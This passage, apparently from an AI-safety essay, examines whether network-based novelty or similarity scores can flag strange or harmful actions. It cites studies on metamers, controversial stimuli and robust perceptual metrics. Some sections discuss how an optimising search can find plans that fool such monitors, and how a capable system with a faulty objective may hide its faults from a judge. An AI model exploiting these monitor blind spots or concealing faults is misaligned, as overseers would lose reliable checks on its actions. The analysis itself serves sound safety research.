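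People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. They could recognise metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell with each stage and was close to chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. All ten standard image networks in the main experiments showed this pattern. Five of them had been ranked on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, and three of those were first, second and fourth when the experiments ran. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results.

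Novelty scores usually use a late layer of the network. If the reference set contains a photograph of a dog, a metamer of that photograph would have a novelty score close to zero, although a person would see only noise. A linear transform fitted to human similarity judgments cannot separate two images with the same embedding. Retraining the whole network might separate them, but none of the training methods that Feather and colleagues tried used human similarity judgments.

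How well people recognised a network's metamers was closely related to how well other networks recognised them. The metamers therefore seem to reflect quirks of one network more than faults common to all of them. As a partial defence, a second network could detect many of them.

### Images on which networks disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for images on which two networks disagree, so that people's answers must contradict at least one of them. For networks $A$ and $B$ and two categories, say 7 and 3, an image's score is

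$$\min\{p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\}$$

Here $p_A(7)$ is the probability network $A$ gives to a 7 being present. If $A$ gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while $B$ gives 0.2 to a 7 and 0.8 to a 3, the score is 0.8. The researchers started from a noise image, adjusted it to raise the score, and counted a score of 0.75 or more as a success.

Thirty people rated 720 such images of digits, along with 100 ordinary handwritten ones, for how likely each digit was to be present. Another 60 people did the same with small pictures of animals and vehicles. When the search looked for images on which two ordinary classifiers disagreed, both were confident about images that meant nothing to people. Training one of the digit classifiers on images without digits as well did not solve the problem. Teaching a system caution by showing it many examples of what to reject could run into the same difficulty.

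On images that came from a search, the networks that best matched people's answers had learned which images are likely as well as how to label them. None reached the noise ceiling. On ordinary handwritten digits, plain classifiers predicted people's answers better than the best of these networks did, so a network's success on ordinary images was a poor guide to its success on the searched ones.

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) extended this idea from labels to similarity in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, using judgments of how different two faces look. They compared six networks that had the same architecture but were trained on different tasks, such as naming a face or recovering its three-dimensional shape and lighting. In each trial, a participant placed six pairs of faces on a vertical scale that ran from the same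 person to the most dissimilar pair. The study had 864 participants.

On randomly chosen pairs of computer-generated faces seen from the front, the six networks predicted people's rankings about equally well. On pairs optimised to make the networks disagree, four of them clearly beat the other two, and the gap between the best networks and the noise ceiling grew. Networks trained on real photographs did better than those trained for the same task on synthetic faces, even though the test faces were synthetic.

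This is the closest test of whether a network's distances still match human judgments on images found by a search. Deciding which of two cases is more novel often means comparing pairs with no item in common, and the participants compared such pairs. The images were also recognisable faces, so a search can find weak points without producing noise. However, the search looked for disagreement between networks, not for strange faces that one network places close to familiar ones. Searching for such faces could reduce that network's match with human judgments further.

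### A search that did not break the match

Wammes, Norman and Turk-Browne (2022), in *Increasing stimulus similarity drives nonmonotonic representational change in hippocampus*, synthesized pairs of images that people perceived to be as similar as a network's features predicted. They needed pairs with graded similarity for a memory experiment, so they started with two noise images and altered both until their features in the network's upper layers reached a chosen correlation. They used eight levels of correlation, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (almost identical). In the four highest layers, the final correlations closely followed the intended ones, while similarity in the lower and middle layers did not vary with the level.

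To test whether people agreed with the network, the researchers asked 30 people to drag the images around a screen so that similar ones lay close together. Across 64 pairs, the correlation between the intended similarity and the average distance on the screen was −0.813, so people tended to place pairs closer together when the network's features made them more similar. The correlation was weaker for individuals, averaging −0.552, but it was negative for all 30.

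This is good evidence that distances in a network's upper layers can correspond to the similarity people perceive, even between synthetic images. It does not contradict the work on metamers, because the two searches had different aims. Wammes and colleagues searched for images with a chosen degree of similarity in the network's features and accepted whatever images resulted. Both images in a pair also came from the same process, so nobody had to compare a synthetic image with the natural photograph whose features it matched.

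A conservative system's search would fall between these two cases. The system would prefer options that do well on the task, and some of those might do well because they are bizarre, even though the system isn't trying to fool the novelty score. The harm depends on how many options the system considers and how often bizarre ones are also attractive. A system that picks among a few ordinary plans is closer to the memory experiment, while one that can shape every detail of a design is closer to the metamers.

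### Training metrics to resist attack

Perceptual metrics have the same weakness. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that earlier studies found neither LPIPS nor DreamSim robust to adversarial perturbations, small changes chosen to mislead a network. DreamSim was vulnerable even though it was trained on human judgments.

The usual defence is adversarial training, which searches at each step for small changes to the input that mislead the network, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LPIPS this way on the human choices in BAPPS and called the result R-LPIPS. The 2025 paper instead builds its metrics on versions of CLIP made to resist attacks on their image labelling, and claims the best robustness so far for a perceptual metric.

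Robustness to small changes gives a novelty score some protection. If an attacker can move an image by at most $\delta$ in feature space, then by the triangle inequality its distance to the nearest familiar example can fall by at most $\delta$. With a threshold of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.2$, a strange image that scores 0.8 still scores at least 0.6 after the attack, so the network flags it. But if the network already places a strange image at a distance of 0.1, robustness doesn't help, because the image passes without any attack. Golan and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers, which can resist quite large changes and still give answers very different from people's.

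Adversarial training seems to help beyond small changes. Feather and colleagues found that it made metamers more recognisable to people in every image network they tested, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than natural photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31). Two networks built in different ways were equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one much better. A developer who measures only robustness could therefore choose the less human-aligned network.

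Ordinary tests may not show the difference either. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that standard and adversarially trained models of hearing made nearly identical predictions of brain responses to natural sounds. Telling the models apart required synthesising sounds on which they disagreed.

Even in a robust network, changes of equal size in the features can differ in how noticeable they are to people. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, reversed the metamer method by starting from a photograph and altering it until a person noticed. They moved the image along directions in the features of an adversarially trained network and adjusted the size of the change after each answer. People were less sensitive to changes in an early layer's features than to changes in later layers' features. A novelty score that relies on early layers may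 therefore react to differences that people don't see. The features in this study summarised texture and ignored position, so the result may not apply to other features.

### Harm that looks ordinary

The last premise is that strange cases are the ones to refer to a person, but some harm isn't strange. A poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one, and Arbital gives the example of a system that produces smiles only by existing means, one of which is heroin.

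Conservatism was meant to help with hidden dangers like poison. If people show a system a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin as a bad example, it may not learn to avoid ricin. The hope is that people can instead show it several good burritos that happen to contain no poison, so that any poison would put a new burrito outside the approved range. This works only if the system's features represent what the burrito contains and not just how it looks.

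Alignment with human similarity judgments could weaken the features a cautious system needs to detect danger. Suppose a system flags burritos by their distance from an approved one, using one feature for shape and another for a toxin. The approved burrito is at (0, 0), a lopsided but safe one is at (0.5, 0), and a poisoned one is at (0, 1). The system correctly flags the poisoned burrito first. But people who compare photographs cannot see the toxin, so a transform fitted to their answers can shrink that feature without fitting the answers any worse. If it shrinks the feature to a tenth, the poisoned burrito is only 0.1 away, and the system flags the lopsided one first. A penalty that keeps the features close to the originals, like gLocal's, would reduce this effect.

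Judgments from better-informed people might avoid the problem. Someone who knows that one of two burritos contains ricin is unlikely to call them alike. Researchers could describe situations to people, including their causes and likely consequences, ask how similar the situations are, and fit the features to the answers. Even then, the features would reflect only the dangers people know about. One participant in an Arbital discussion argued that conservative concepts need little separate work, because a system that can easily learn what is definitely a burrito can use that knowledge to earn its reward. Another objected that this assumes a perfect judge of burritos, one that can't be fooled even by a poison its builders had never heard of.

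### Strange things that do no harm

A system that refers every strange action to a person wastes that person's time, because many strange actions are harmless. Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of which are harmful. People would find 200 of the actions strange, including six of the harmful ones. If the system's novelty scores matched human judgments perfectly, it would flag those 200. The person checking them would find about one harmful action in every 33 and might start approving them without looking. The system would miss the other four harmful actions even with perfect alignment, because people do not find them strange.

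Alignment could still remove false alarms that people would not raise. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that makes painted screwdrivers and can distinguish shades of paint much more finely than it can mix them, so every screwdriver it makes differs measurably from the approved ones. People would ignore such a tiny difference, and features fitted to their judgments would leave it out. With fewer pointless flags, the system could use a lower threshold for the same amount of checking and catch more of the harmful actions that do look a little odd.

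Flagging unusual steps for the user to decide on is also safer than forbidding them. In Arbital's example, making a burrito with a nanomachine might have a lower impact and fewer side effects than any conventional method, and a system that refused every unusual step would miss that plan.

Aligned features might also help a system learn from the person's decisions. When someone rejects a flagged case, the system can treat similar cases as suspect, which works best if it judges similarity as the person does. Sucholutsky and Griffiths's theory partly supports this, since a learner that shares its teacher's sense of similarity needs the fewest answers to place a new object. But the theory is about placing objects, and two cases that people find alike can still differ in whether they do harm.

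### Asking a model directly

Developers could also ask a general-purpose AI model whether people would find a case odd, instead of using distances. The question can include context that image features miss, such as the kitchen knife being in a school bag, and facts that no photograph shows, such as what is in the burrito.

Models predict some human answers well. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes Centaur, a model built to predict how people behave in psychology experiments. It beat established models of cognition every time in the equivalent of 16 contests of ten experiments each. But choices in experiments are quite different from opinions about whether a plan is odd. In a small study of images by Chhetri and colleagues, a prompted model matched people's exact judgments of novelty much more often than their judgments of surprise.

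Anyone who can ask whether a case is odd can also ask whether it would do harm, which is what the user wants to know. Asking about harm could catch heroin and ricin, which a judgment of oddness would miss. Oddness is useful as a second check, because a case can look odd for reasons that nobody has yet connected with harm.

An answer in words also has weaknesses. A search can find plans that the model wrongly approves, just as it can find images that a network wrongly places close to familiar ones. If the system under review also gives the answers, its errors as a judge will probably resemble its errors as a planner. Taylor and colleagues warn that a capable system with a faulty objective has an incentive to hide the fault. Using a distance from a separate, fixed network avoids this conflict of interest, and the distance takes little enough computation to calculate for every option.

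Using both checks could make a search much less dangerous. In the screwdriver example, a single check that catches 99% of bizarre designs fails 63% of the time when the system picks the cheapest design. If a second check also catches 99% and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, a bizarre design passes both once in 10,000 times, and the system picks one about 1% of the time. If both checks make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 63%. Feather and colleagues found that one network's metamers often fail on other networks, which is a reason to expect a figure below 63%, although networks trained on similar data are unlikely to make independent mistakes.
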